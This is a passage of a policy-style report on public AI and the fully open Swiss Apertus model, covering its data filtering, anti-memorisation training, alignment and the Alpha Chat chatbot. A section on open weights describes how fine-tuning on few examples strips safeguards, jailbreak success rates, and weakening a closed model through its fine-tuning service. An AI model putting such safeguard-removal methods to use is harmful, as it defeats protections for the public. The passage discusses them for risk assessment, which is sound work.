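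Free open-weight models from companies are a harder problem for the argument. Meta, Google and several Chinese firms already give away models that are better than anything a public body has trained. Commercial hosts run them cheaply, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them without a host. A government could use these models instead of building its own. Bdeir's argument for openness does not rule this out, because a company that published everything could satisfy it. In the interview that Graham edited, she said that people everywhere should be able to contribute to technology, that AI grew out of open source and that outsiders need to examine systems that make mistakes.

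Tan and colleagues reply that companies can change their minds. Meta's licence for its Llama models contained restrictions and let Meta revoke permission, and the company could stop releasing new models at any time. Their figures from May 2025 show how much people depended on such releases. On Hugging Face, users downloaded one small Llama model about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for the nonprofit EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for a version of OLMo.

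The reply is only partly convincing. A company cannot delete copies people have already downloaded, so its change of mind would mostly affect future models. Users would fall behind gradually and could switch to another company's release in the meantime. But company models rarely allow the examination that Bdeir wants. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the main open-source definition requires.

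Singapore's experience supports both sides. Its public programme trained the first versions of SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch. Sanders and Schneier report that the programme later switched to adapting open-weight models from Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, whose training data is secret. Evidently, the companies' free models were good enough that training a public one looked like poor value. An upcoming version will instead use Apertus, a fully open model that exists only because Switzerland paid for it.

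Free models therefore weaken the case for many public bodies to train their own, but there is still a case for at least one to do so as insurance. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, similarly asks that there continue to be at least one fully open model near the frontier. Free models do little to weaken the case for a public service that runs models, since most people cannot run a large one themselves.

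### What a public provider can supply

Public bodies have already built working models. Besides Apertus and SEA-LION, Tan and colleagues mention GPT-SW3, which Swedish developers trained because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and other Nordic languages. The Public AI Network hopes for more ambitious projects, such as a free medical service whose public purpose could persuade cautious hospitals to share their data.

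Lockwood thinks companies already have reason to work on such problems, because hungry and sick people make poor customers. This is a weak answer for problems that mainly affect people with little money, since a company that helped them would bear the cost while its competitors shared the benefit. His objection about staff is more serious. AI experts can earn far more in industry, and he calls the hope of finding "more affordable mission-driven staff" absurd. But a few universities found such staff for Apertus. About 20 people spent much of their time on the project over six months, and some 80 others did less. Maintenance is harder to staff. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told Sanders and Schneier that much of the upkeep of a public model does not lead to publications or help a researcher get tenure.

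Tisné thought a public body should supply data, which he considered a tighter bottleneck than computing power. *Public AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that draws on the Bertelsmann Stiftung's paper, partly supports him. It argues that public projects depend less on dominant companies for data and models than for computing, so they face fewer obstacles with the first two. It also recommends creating datasets for particular purposes, especially for languages underrepresented in training data, rather than publishing as much data as possible.

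Tan and colleagues identify a different bottleneck. They write that research funding sometimes covers training but rarely covers inference, so many published models go unused by most people. The two views are compatible because they concern different tasks. Developers need recordings of Amazonian languages to train a model on them, however many chips they have, and somebody must then provide chips to run the trained model for users.

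The need for chips raises another objection, which is that public money will flow back to the companies whose power the public option is meant to reduce. The Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus contains nearly 11,000 Nvidia chips. Jourdan (2026) recounts in *Behind the scenes* that the Inference Utility began when the Apertus team introduced the utility's founders to AWS, whose engineers helped them work out how much computing they would need. Sitaraman and Parek warn that contracts with dominant suppliers can entrench those suppliers and leave governments less able to act on their own. Even Tan and colleagues concede that Meta would gain if governments paid to run open models, because cheaper inference makes the products built on those models more valuable.

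Advocates of public AI mostly accept that they cannot avoid this. The Bertelsmann Stiftung proposes a "gradient of publicness", on which a project can become more public one layer at a time, starting with data and models. Lockwood goes further and sees nothing wrong with buying from industry, because American national laboratories have worked with technology companies for decades.

Whether a supplier can stop the service matters more than whether it profits. Nvidia cannot easily take back a chip that a Swiss centre has bought, but a cloud company can end a donation. A public provider can limit this risk by owning some of its machines and spreading the rest over several suppliers, as the Inference Utility does with computing partners in five countries. A public option could reduce its users' dependence on any one model company, but it would still pay Nvidia and do little to reduce concentration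 in chips.

### Political control and accountability

Voters can remove a government that runs a public service badly, but ChatGPT's users have no such power over OpenAI. The Public AI Network cites the BBC as an institution with a public purpose in its charter and the freedom to pursue it. The network expects that accountable developers would sometimes reject a feature, such as one that made disinformation easier to produce.

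Governments can also misuse what they control. The Roosevelt Institute, which supports public options, acknowledges that a corrupt administration can exploit them to enrich itself between elections. Lockwood calls the claim that a government system would be free of conflicts of interest "patently absurd."

A chatbot would also give a government an unusually direct way to influence what people read. Operators normally start every conversation with standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the model follows in its answers. The Inference Utility has separate system prompts for Switzerland and Singapore and invites each community to decide what its own should contain. A government that controlled the prompt could change how the chatbot described a protest or a candidate. Users might not notice, since they usually don't see the prompt.

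Several safeguards would help. The operator could publish the prompt and every change to it. If the weights are open, other people can run the same model without the government's instructions and compare the answers. Dissatisfied users can also switch to a private service, which they could not do under a public monopoly. Switching is harder for people whose language no company supports.

Tan and colleagues cite CERN and the World Wide Web Consortium as public-minded institutions that resist capture. CERN serves physicists and the Consortium writes technical standards for the web, so neither is a close match for a public chatbot, which would have to answer political questions from ordinary people every day. The BBC's task is more similar, and British governments and broadcasters have argued about its independence for most of its history.

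Independence from politicians can also reduce accountability. Elected representatives have little say over the Apertus model, for example, even though public money paid for it. Sanders and Schneier note that citizens expect more oversight of a public water or electricity company.

Current AI has gone further in the same direction. Its mix of funders makes it hard for any one government to take it over, but neither voters in France or Kenya nor the people who use its chatbot can remove its managers. Current AI has therefore offered less evidence for accountability than for any other premise of the argument. The Inference Cooperative gives every member a vote. That rule would be hard to apply to a free service with no membership, but Current AI could reserve seats on its governing body for users and for the communities that supply its data.

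## What counts as open: weights, data and the Apertus model

Developers call a model "open" whether they have published only its weights, every step of its training, or something in between. The Swiss developers of Apertus, the model behind Current AI's chatbot, describe it as fully open. The value of that label depends on what people can do with the published parts.

### Three degrees of openness

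Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples, such as court judgments or conversations in Swahili. But the weights reveal little about the model's training data. A researcher can test how the model behaves, but cannot look up whether the data included a particular newspaper or the questions in a particular exam.

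Open-source AI has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Developers have to release the weights, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That includes where to get any data that is public or for sale. As BigDATAwire (2024) reported, developers do not have to release the data itself.

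A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code and its training data, or the means to rebuild that data.

| | Open-weight model | Open-source AI (2024 definition) | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Yes, within the licence | Yes, for any purpose | Yes, within the licence |
| Modify | By changing the finished weights | Also by changing the training code | Also by changing the training data |
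| Inspect | Weights and behaviour | Also the code and a description of the data | Also the data |
| Rebuild | No | A roughly equivalent model | Nearly the same model, at great expense |

The Open Source Initiative deliberately left the data out of the requirements in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, arguing that requiring all of it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. All Things Open, an open-source news site, gives a legal reason. Exceptions in European Union law let developers train on copyrighted text but not redistribute it. Requiring publication would also exclude any model trained on private medical records.

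This compromise requires outsiders to trust the description of the data, so they could miss problems like one the Apertus team found in its own. The team searched its data for questions from the tests it planned to use and found hundreds that someone had translated into another language. Leaving them in would have inflated the model's scores, and a written description of the data would not have revealed them.

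A model can also fail the definition because of its licence, even if its developers have published a great deal. The Open Source Initiative found that Pythia and OLMo passed, while BLOOM, a multilingual model from a large research collaboration, would pass only if its licence changed. In *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, the Initiative reported that about half of the models it looked at had no licence, which leaves users unsure what they may do with them.

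Developers rarely meet the requirement on data, and none of the sixteen releases in Mozilla's 2026 review met it. The review also lists ten licensing points, such as free redistribution, from the Initiative's older definition of open-source software. That definition has no rule on training data, so a release can do well on all ten even if its developers don't disclose what data they used. According to *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence that the Initiative approves.

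Pythia and OLMo had already met the requirement, so the result does not mean that it is impossible to meet. The introduction to Mozilla's report also praises the Swiss developers for releasing weights, data and training code, so Apertus was presumably not one of the sixteen.

### How the Swiss team built Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Both were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a program splits text into. Around 40% of the text was in languages other than English.

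Most of the text came from the web, and the team began by removing sites whose owners had refused AI crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages automatically. Site owners can list the crawlers they refuse in a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these files usually check only the version in force when the crawler visited. If a newspaper first refused AI crawlers in 2023, developers go on using its 2016 articles from older collections.

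The Apertus team applied websites' opt-outs from crawling retroactively. It listed the million English and million non-English web domains that supplied the most text, and fetched their robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025. If a site blocked even one crawler on a list from eleven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl, the team deleted all of that site's text from the training data, going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

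The rule is generous to owners who have refused, because blocking a single company is enough. It does less for other owners, because the team treated a missing robots.txt file as consent and did not check smaller sites outside the two lists. An owner who refused in February 2025 was too late for the first version of Apertus, and nobody can remove the articles from weights that people have already downloaded.

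The team used search patterns to find personal data such as email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers, and replaced them with markers. Names, home addresses and medical details don't follow regular patterns, so they stayed in. The team also deleted the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic, but only in nine languages.

### Training against memorising

A language model can learn a passage so well that it repeats it word for word, which may breach copyright or expose private information. Apertus's developers tried to prevent this with a method called Goldfish loss. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text during training. Normally every token counts towards it. Goldfish loss leaves out about one token in fifty:

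L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the model gave to the actual token xᵢ, given the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if the program skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The program selects which tokens to skip by applying a fixed formula to the 50 preceding tokens, so it skips the same token every time the same passage appears. The model is therefore never trained to predict that token in that place. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, its output usually departs from the original there.

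To test the method, the team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, repeating some up to 128 times. It then gave the model the start of each passage and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the original. The average overlap was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the passage had appeared in the training data 128 times or not at all.

The method failed on 22 of the 10,672 passages, where the overlap reached at least 0.7. All 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these works with slightly different spacing or line breaks, which change the result of the formula. The program therefore skips different tokens in each copy, and the model can learn the whole text by combining them. Popular song lyrics and widely reposted news articles circulate in much the same way, and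 many are still under copyright.

### Teaching the model how to answer

After this first training, the team fine-tuned Apertus on about four million sample requests and answers. It dropped examples whose licences forbade commercial use or imposed conditions on reuse. In a trial on the smaller model, this lowered the average score across 13 tests from 0.443 to 0.417. The team accepted the loss so that others could use the model freely.

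The last stage was alignment, which steers a model towards some kinds of answer and away from others. A classifier sorted about 453,000 requests into ordinary and controversial ones. For ordinary requests, an existing scoring model rated possible answers on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. For the roughly 73,000 controversial ones, another language model was given the Swiss AI Charter and rated how well each answer followed it, from 1 to 9.

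The team based the charter, which is just over two pages long, on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and respect for several languages. One of its eleven articles requires that humans keep ultimate control and that the AI never seek power or try to preserve itself. The training program compared each answer's rating with the ratings of ten answers from Apertus itself. It then made high-ranking answers more likely and low-ranking ones less likely, while limiting how far the model could move from its starting point.

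The sorting was rough. The classifier agreed with human volunteers only 73% of the time, so the charter will not have been applied to some political questions. The team's survey found 97% public agreement with the charter, but that figure excludes people who answered "neutral". With them included, about 91% of the answers were still in favour.

### What it costs to honour opt-outs

AI companies have often suggested that they need copyrighted text to make good models. Several members of the Apertus team tested part of this claim by training otherwise identical models with and without text from sites that refuse crawlers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference in performance the "data compliance gap".

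Researchers trained small models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. One model used the full collection, and another used a version that was 8% smaller because it excluded sites that had opted out by January 2025. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%. A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers whether or not they had opted out, averaged 42.6%.

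These averages support the conclusion that respecting opt-outs lowers general performance only slightly, but the tests could not have detected a modest drop. The model that respected opt-outs came out ahead only because of one test, which involves working out what pronouns refer to. On the other nine, it was behind by 0.3 points. Both models also scored about 20% on a test with five possible answers to each question, which is what guessing would achieve. If neither model can answer the questions, their scores will be about the same regardless of their training data.

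The loss in performance was clearer in medicine. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that allowed crawling, and trained it further with and without pages from medical sites that had opted out. Including those pages raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a test of facts about health and science. Medical publishers are among the largest sites to have opted out, and fewer other sites carry the same material.

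News is different because other sites copy it. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with a New York Times page. These made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% of the filtered one, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished. The filter does not find all the copies, so the model can still learn what the Times reported. This partly explains both why honouring opt-outs does the model little harm and why it gives publishers limited protection.

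The filter still had some effect on memorization. The model trained on data filtered for opt-outs repeated shorter stretches of Times articles and answered 27.5% of questions about their contents correctly, compared with 28.9% for the other model.

Judging by this experiment, a developer can probably respect robots.txt without ruining a general model. The results may not hold for much larger models or after many more sites opt out. They also do not measure the full advantage of commercial developers, who can train on licensed archives and private data that neither version of the collection contained.

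### How far "fully open" goes

The European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-funded project that checks releases part by part, examined the first version of Apertus in September 2025. It found that the weights, training code and training data were all available and well documented. It recorded mostly minor gaps, such as the lack of a peer-reviewed paper. Apertus is exceptionally open by the usual standards of the field, but four of its features make it debatable whether the label "open" fits.

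The Apertus team published code that recreates the training data from public collections, along with the robots.txt files and lists of blocked sites, so others can repeat the filtering. This satisfies the definition of a fully open model and avoids some of the legal risk of redistributing the text. But the scripts work only while the original collections remain online. If their owners delete pages, a later rebuild will produce a slightly different dataset.

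Most people could not rebuild the model itself. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the larger version would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost nearly $18 million, more than five times the value of Current AI's first grants. In practice, most users can benefit from the published data by searching it or reusing parts of it in smaller models.

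**Help from less open models.** The data used to align Apertus is open, but it was produced partly with models whose developers keep their own training data secret. Some of the sample answers came from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. A Qwen model also sorted the controversial requests and rated how well the answers followed the Swiss charter. Outsiders can read the charter and the team's instructions to the model, but they cannot find out why it rated one answer above another or what political slant it may have picked up in training.

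**Conditions for downloading Apertus 1.5.** CSCS and the two universities released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, and CSCS (2026) again called the model fully open. To download it from Hugging Face, however, users must log in, share an email address and username, and accept an acceptable use policy as well as the open-source Apache licence, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*.

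The conditions seem light in practice. One user has converted the smaller model into a text-only version, published it as *Apertus 1.5 8B* under the same terms, and approves every request automatically. But a use policy can conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose. Under the Swiss National AI Institute's policy for the first version, users agreed to protect the two universities against legal claims arising from their use of the model. The Apache licence alone places no such duty on ordinary users. The developers of Apertus 1.5 publish far more than most, but whether the model is open source in the strict sense depends on the terms of its policy.

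European law also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The AI Accountability Lab's independent evaluation, *Apertus v1.5*, found that the summary for Apertus was available without logging in, and that the developers disclosed using crawlers but gave no details of how they used them.

**Dependence on Common Crawl.** Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2007 and gives the archive away. All the English web collections used to train Apertus derive from it. On 4 November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that the archive held millions of paywalled news articles, and that OpenAI, Google and other companies had trained models on it. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarised the investigation. Many news sites send the full article to every visitor's browser and then run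 a script that hides it from people who have not paid, so a crawler that does not run the script receives the whole text.

Reisner also accused the foundation of misleading publishers who had asked it to remove their work, writing that it "appears to be lying to publishers" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*). Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight*. He called the accusation untrue and said that the article misrepresented how the organisation worked. He also wrote that Common Crawl "communicates honestly with publishers who contact us", according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*.

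The dispute over paywalls is partly about what words mean. A crawler can copy an article without logging in or breaking any security, and the publisher can still fairly say it never meant to give the article away. The accusation about removals concerns facts, so it can't be answered with a general assurance of good faith.

Apertus is better protected from this problem than most models that use Common Crawl. If a newspaper refused AI crawlers by January 2025, the team deleted its articles even where the archive had kept them. Fan and colleagues found that news sites were prominent among those that had opted out. But the deletions did not protect publishers that relied on a paywall and never changed their robots.txt file, or articles that other sites had copied. The Apertus team is committed to consent, but it relies on an archive whose own handling of consent is in dispute. Because the team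 published its sources and filters, a publisher can at least check what happened to its articles, which few other developers make possible.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a closed model can screen requests, suspend users, correct a fault or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer has none of these controls over their copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards, such as the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

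Removing these safeguards takes little work. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could undo even methods designed to resist tampering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes training that resists tampering as promising but early-stage, along with "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. For now, the realistic aim is to make safeguards harder to remove.

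Developers therefore need to judge an open model by more than how it behaves at release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that, before release, they try to make the most dangerous version they can by fine-tuning the model for tasks such as cyberattacks or biological misuse. They would then compare the result with what other models already offer.

The Apertus team accepted that users could remove the model's safeguards. It did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal, and left that protection to whoever runs the model. On a standard test of harmful requests, the larger version complied with 10% of direct requests and 36% of those that used human-written jailbreaks.

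The team presented its data filters as another safeguard, because a model cannot easily reproduce information it was never trained on. But the filters targeted opt-outs, personal data and abusive language, and none was designed to remove knowledge useful for making weapons. The team also tested the model by hand on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, and found nothing serious enough to delay the release.

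*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a paper from April 2026, disputes that restricting weights would solve the problem. It cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to weaken the safeguards of one of the company's closed models, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. Closed models are therefore vulnerable to the same technique whenever a company lets customers fine-tune them. However, the company can inspect the examples that customers upload, block an attacker's account or close the service, while the developer of an open model can do none of this once the weights are released.

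Outsiders can find and repair faults in an open model. The Apertus team released copies of the model from different points in its training, so researchers can trace when a fault appeared. It also set up a public page for reporting problems. Closed models can benefit too, because companies often adopt safety methods that researchers developed on open ones, according to the 2025 update.

This reply works well for accidental faults. A hospital that learns its model gives wrong doses in Romansh will want the corrected version. But it does not work for deliberate misuse, because someone who has removed the safeguards has no reason to install an update. The right balance therefore depends on how much harm the model could help a malicious user do. Apertus adds little to that danger now, since more capable open-weight models are already free. The objection would be more serious if public bodies achieved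 the Bertelsmann Stiftung's goal of a fully open model near the frontier.

Most of the risk comes from releasing the weights, because an attacker needs nothing else to run and fine-tune a model. The training data and code are more useful to people who want to audit the model, trace its errors or build a better version. A developer who has already decided to publish the weights therefore has a good safety reason to publish the data and code too.

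## Alpha Chat and the plan for a complete open stack

Apertus fills one layer of the stack, but Current AI wants open parts at every layer, from chips to applications, because a supplier that controls even one layer can raise its prices or withdraw its service. A complete open stack would let a ministry or a small company replace any part of its AI product without the supplier's permission. People who build open models have reached a similar view. EPFL's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* reports that a clear message from their meeting was that collaboration "cannot stop at publishing weights".

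### AI Potluck and its contributors

AI Potluck is Current AI's attempt to assemble such a stack. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes it as a 12-month sprint to build an easy-to-use AI product "entirely from open-source components". The product is meant to be vertically integrated, with one project combining all the layers and making sure they work together. The name refers to a dinner where every guest brings a dish.

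Ten organisations built Alpha Chat, the project's first milestone. The Next Web names three of them: Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab. It lists a model, safety tools and computing power among the contributions, but does not say which organisation supplied each.

The model, Apertus, is the only piece with a known maker. The Swiss institutions behind it may not be among the ten, since it was already free for anyone to use. Of the others, Hugging Face distributes models and Mozilla's AI company makes open tools for building applications, so each could have contributed something it already had.

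Bdeir said the team finished in seven weeks because the open-source world is "full of incredible building blocks". That is probably right, but it makes the speed less impressive as engineering. A single developer can connect a downloaded model to an existing chat interface in an afternoon. Getting ten organisations to agree on a working product in seven weeks is harder, so the speed is better evidence that Current AI can coordinate than that it can build.

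### Why Current AI chose Apertus

EPFL reports that Current AI selected Apertus after an independent evaluation of the available open-weight models on four criteria: provenance integrity, openness, governance and multilingual capability. EPFL does not define the criteria, name the evaluator or give any scores, but Apertus's record suggests what each criterion probably covered.

Provenance integrity concerns where the training data came from and whether the developers had a right to use it. Governance presumably covers who controls the model. Apertus does well on both because its team honoured websites' opt-outs and public institutions run the project. Its published code and multilingual training text count in its favour on the other two.

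Apertus was nearly the only model that could have met all four of Current AI's criteria. Alibaba's Qwen models handle many languages, but the company keeps their training data secret. OLMo is as open as Apertus, but its training text is mostly English, and a private nonprofit controls the model.

General ability was not one of the four criteria, though the evaluators may have required a minimum. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the Apertus project's leaders, as saying that the model "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Apertus therefore suits an organisation that wants to prove an open product is possible, but a user who only wants the best answer would have ranked the models differently.

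### Open parts and remaining dependencies

| Layer | Open parts that exist | What Alpha Chat uses | Main remaining dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processor designs, mostly for lighter work | Supplier not named | Nvidia and a few other chip companies |
| Computing service | Software for running models | Provider not named | Whoever owns the data centre |
| Data | Web archives, with published filters | The Apertus training data | Common Crawl |
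| Model | Apertus, OLMo and others | Apertus | Closed-data models that helped align it |
| Safety tools | Filters for questions and answers | Tool not named | Depends on the tool |
| Application | Chat interfaces and tools for agents | Its own open-source code | None known |

Chips are the least open layer. Nvidia keeps the designs of its AI chips secret, and developers usually program them through CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software. The main open alternative is RISC-V, a set of basic processor instructions that anyone can design a chip around without paying a licence fee. But somebody still has to design a chip fast enough for a large language model, then pay one of the few factories that could make it.

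Bdeir's background in open hardware helps only a little here. Her littleBits modules were circuits simple enough that a small workshop could make something similar from the published designs. A factory for advanced chips costs well over $10 billion, at least four times what Current AI hopes to raise in five years, so "from chips to apps" can hardly mean that Current AI will make its own chips for data centres.

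A more realistic aim is to run the same model on several companies' chips. The Public AI Inference Utility, the nonprofit service that offers Apertus to the public, already works with more than one supplier. Jourdan credits both AWS and Intel, an Nvidia competitor, with helping to launch it. Intel's chips are proprietary too, but an operator that can switch suppliers is in a stronger position when one raises its prices.

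Computing services are easier to spread around than chips. Public AI set aside more than 115,000 chip-hours across 20 clusters to serve Apertus in September 2025, according to its *With love, from Switzerland*. That equals about 160 chips running day and night for the month. The partners listed in Public AI's *Try Apertus* include AWS, the European cloud company Exoscale, and public computing centres in Switzerland and Australia. AWS describes the utility as a layer that combines these partners' machines behind a single interface, so developers don't have to deal with each partner separately.

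Alpha Chat could use the same service. Hugging Face gives developers instructions for using the larger version of Apertus through its own site, with Public AI doing the computing. This arrangement would be convenient because Hugging Face also helped build Alpha Chat. However, neither EPFL nor The Next Web identifies the chatbot's computing provider, so an outsider cannot tell how much Alpha Chat depends on any one supplier.

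A complete stack requires more than a list of data sources. EPFL reports that participants in the meeting of model builders pointed out that reproducing a model also requires its developers' decisions about cleaning the text, their schedule for mixing different kinds of data, and the engineering context. Apertus's published code covers much of this, so Alpha Chat inherits an unusually well-documented data layer, along with the reliance on Common Crawl.

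Safety tools have had less attention than models. In *ROOST*, Mozilla president Mark Surman and Bdeir argue that many startups, nonprofits and governments lack even basic safety tools that large technology companies have. The ROOST project, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, aims to supply them, with backing from large technology companies and philanthropies. Mozilla's AI company also offers any-guardrail, an open package for adding safety filters to a product, which is listed in *A Unified Foundation for AI Applications*.

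Either project could supply this layer of Alpha Chat, but no one has publicly confirmed that either does. The choice matters because the Apertus team left protection against jailbreaks to whoever runs the model, so if the filter is weak, the chatbot has little else to stop a determined user.

The application is the easiest layer to open, because code costs almost nothing to copy and runs on ordinary computers. Public AI based its chat interface on OpenWebUI, an open-source program. The layers of the stack are therefore more open the further they are from the hardware.

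### How Alpha Chat handles a message

Published accounts of Alpha Chat describe only part of how it would answer a question such as when a local clinic opens. The rest of this description is based on the usual design of such systems.

1. The web page sends the question to a server. Current AI and its project partners operate the application, so they are responsible for this step.
2. A safety tool may check the question for dangerous or abusive content. A partner supplied safety tools, but whether they screen questions, answers or both is undocumented.
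3. The application combines the question with the earlier conversation and a system prompt. Alpha Chat's system prompt is undocumented, though it would be the obvious place for an instruction not to pose as a person.
4. The application sends this text to a computing provider, which runs Apertus on its chips. The provider and the size of the model are undocumented.
5. Apertus may need outside information. In that case it writes a request for a tool, such as a web search. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. Alpha Chat does use tools and shows them to the user, but there is no published list of them.
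6. The finished answer returns to the user's screen, perhaps after another safety check, which is also undocumented.

The size of the model affects who could run a copy of Alpha Chat. A computer normally stores each weight in two bytes, so the larger Apertus, with 70 billion weights, takes up about 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the provider has to split the model between at least two chips. The smaller version takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end graphics card. If Alpha Chat uses the smaller version, a school could run the whole system on its own premises, but most schools would need a hosting company for the larger one.

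The computing provider also matters for privacy, because it has to receive the text of the conversation to answer. A separate company running the safety filter would receive it too. Open code lets outsiders check what the application sends, but not what a provider does with it.

### Design choices

EPFL says several features of Alpha Chat are intended to give users more visibility and control. It doesn't give a specific reason for each one, but most have a fairly clear purpose.

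The chatbot does not present itself as a person. A model trained on human writing readily generates claims about having feelings or a childhood, and people may then trust it too much or confide in it as they would in a friend. Avoiding such claims makes the chatbot somewhat less charming. It may also be hard to guarantee, since a system prompt instruction makes them less likely but does not rule them out.

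It also does not encourage people to keep using it for as long as possible. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, and one that sells subscriptions wants customers to feel they use the product enough to renew. Current AI offers its service for free and pays to compute every answer, so it saves money when users get what they need and leave. This makes its policy easier to believe than the same promise from a commercial rival.

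Users can see how much time and energy they have spent. "Energy" here presumably means electricity, although EPFL does not explain how the developers calculate it. A simple estimate for one answer would be:

E = n × P × t / u

Here n is the number of chips running the model, P is the power each chip draws, t is the time the answer takes, and u is the number of users the group of chips serves at once. For example, if four chips that each draw 700 watts serve 20 people at once, a ten-second answer uses 1,400 joules, or about 0.4 watt-hours. That is enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for a little over two minutes.

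The result depends heavily on u, which the user cannot see. If only two people were using the same chips, the figure would be ten times as high. The formula also leaves out cooling and the energy used to train the model. The display can still help people compare a short question with a long one, but no one can compare Alpha Chat with another chatbot unless the developers publish their method.

Users can delete all their data with one click. How much this protects their privacy depends on which data the operators hold and whether the deletion also removes the computing provider's copies. It also depends on whether people need an account, which EPFL does not mention. A chatbot without accounts collects less personal information, but it has to recognise the user's browser to find the conversations to delete.

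A "transparent view" shows the tools Alpha Chat uses as it uses them. Open-source software can already collect this information. Mozilla's tinyagent records each model call and tool use, along with the number of tokens and the cost, according to *A Unified Foundation for AI Applications*. Someone checking an answer about the clinic could use the view to see whether the chatbot had searched the web or relied on what the model learned in training. The view does not show why the model chose one wording or fact over another, since that depends on billions of weights that nobody can read as a list of reasons.

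### Version 0.2

AI Potluck had introduced a second version, Alpha v0.2, by the end of October 2026. Its announcement, *Make AI Yours*, carries the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules." The slogan suggests a focus on letting people adapt the chatbot, whereas the features EPFL described at the launch mostly help them monitor and limit it.

The slogan alone does not make clear what version 0.2 offers. "Your data" might mean that users can add their own documents or that they can keep their conversations on their own machine, which would be quite different products. "Your rules" might mean a system prompt that each community writes for itself, which the Inference Utility already allows.

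A newer model could also improve Alpha Chat, which launched before the public release of Apertus 1.5. EPFL says Apertus 1.5 follows instructions better and supports tools better, and both changes would help a chatbot that relies on tools. But Apertus 1.5 comes with a use policy, so adopting it would raise the question of whether AI Potluck still consists entirely of open-source parts.

### The agreement with Sakana AI

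Current AI's other work on a stack is its agreement with Sakana AI, which covers Japanese and communities in the Global South. The Next Web's report on the agreement mentions no budget, deadline or other partners. It also mentions no finished output, but the agreement was still new in July.

Sakana AI already has a product for Japanese, a model called Namazu. The company says it took open-weight models that others had published and trained them further for the Japanese language, culture and business context. This is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. Namazu can search the web and run code, and Sakana AI recommends it to teams that build products for customers in Japan.

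This approach could conflict with the standards Current AI applied to Alpha Chat. Open-weight models are often released without their training data, so a stack built on them might fail to meet the provenance standard even if it worked well in Japanese. The partners could avoid this problem by adapting Apertus instead, but it might be a weaker starting model.

Sakana AI also specialises in orchestration, using software to direct each task to the model that suits it best. The company argues in its account of a partnership with Nvidia that no single model is likely to be best at every task and language. Orchestration would suit a public stack because a community could add a small model for its own language and leave other tasks to a general one. But according to the same account, Sakana AI relies on Nvidia for models to orchestrate and for the infrastructure to run them, so the Japanese project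 may depend on the same chip supplier as the Swiss one.

Japanese is also an odd language to start with for a project about neglected communities. Japan is rich and has a huge amount of digital text, and commercial models already handle its language well. The software for adapting and combining models could be useful elsewhere, but the Japanese data could not, so a community with few written texts would still have to collect some first.

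### Users, tests and upkeep

Neither EPFL's announcement nor The Next Web's report includes user numbers, a safety test or an evaluation of answers for Alpha Chat. Both date from around the launch, when there was little usage to count, though the developers could have tested the chatbot's safety before releasing it. Public AI, by comparison, reported its number of users after a week.

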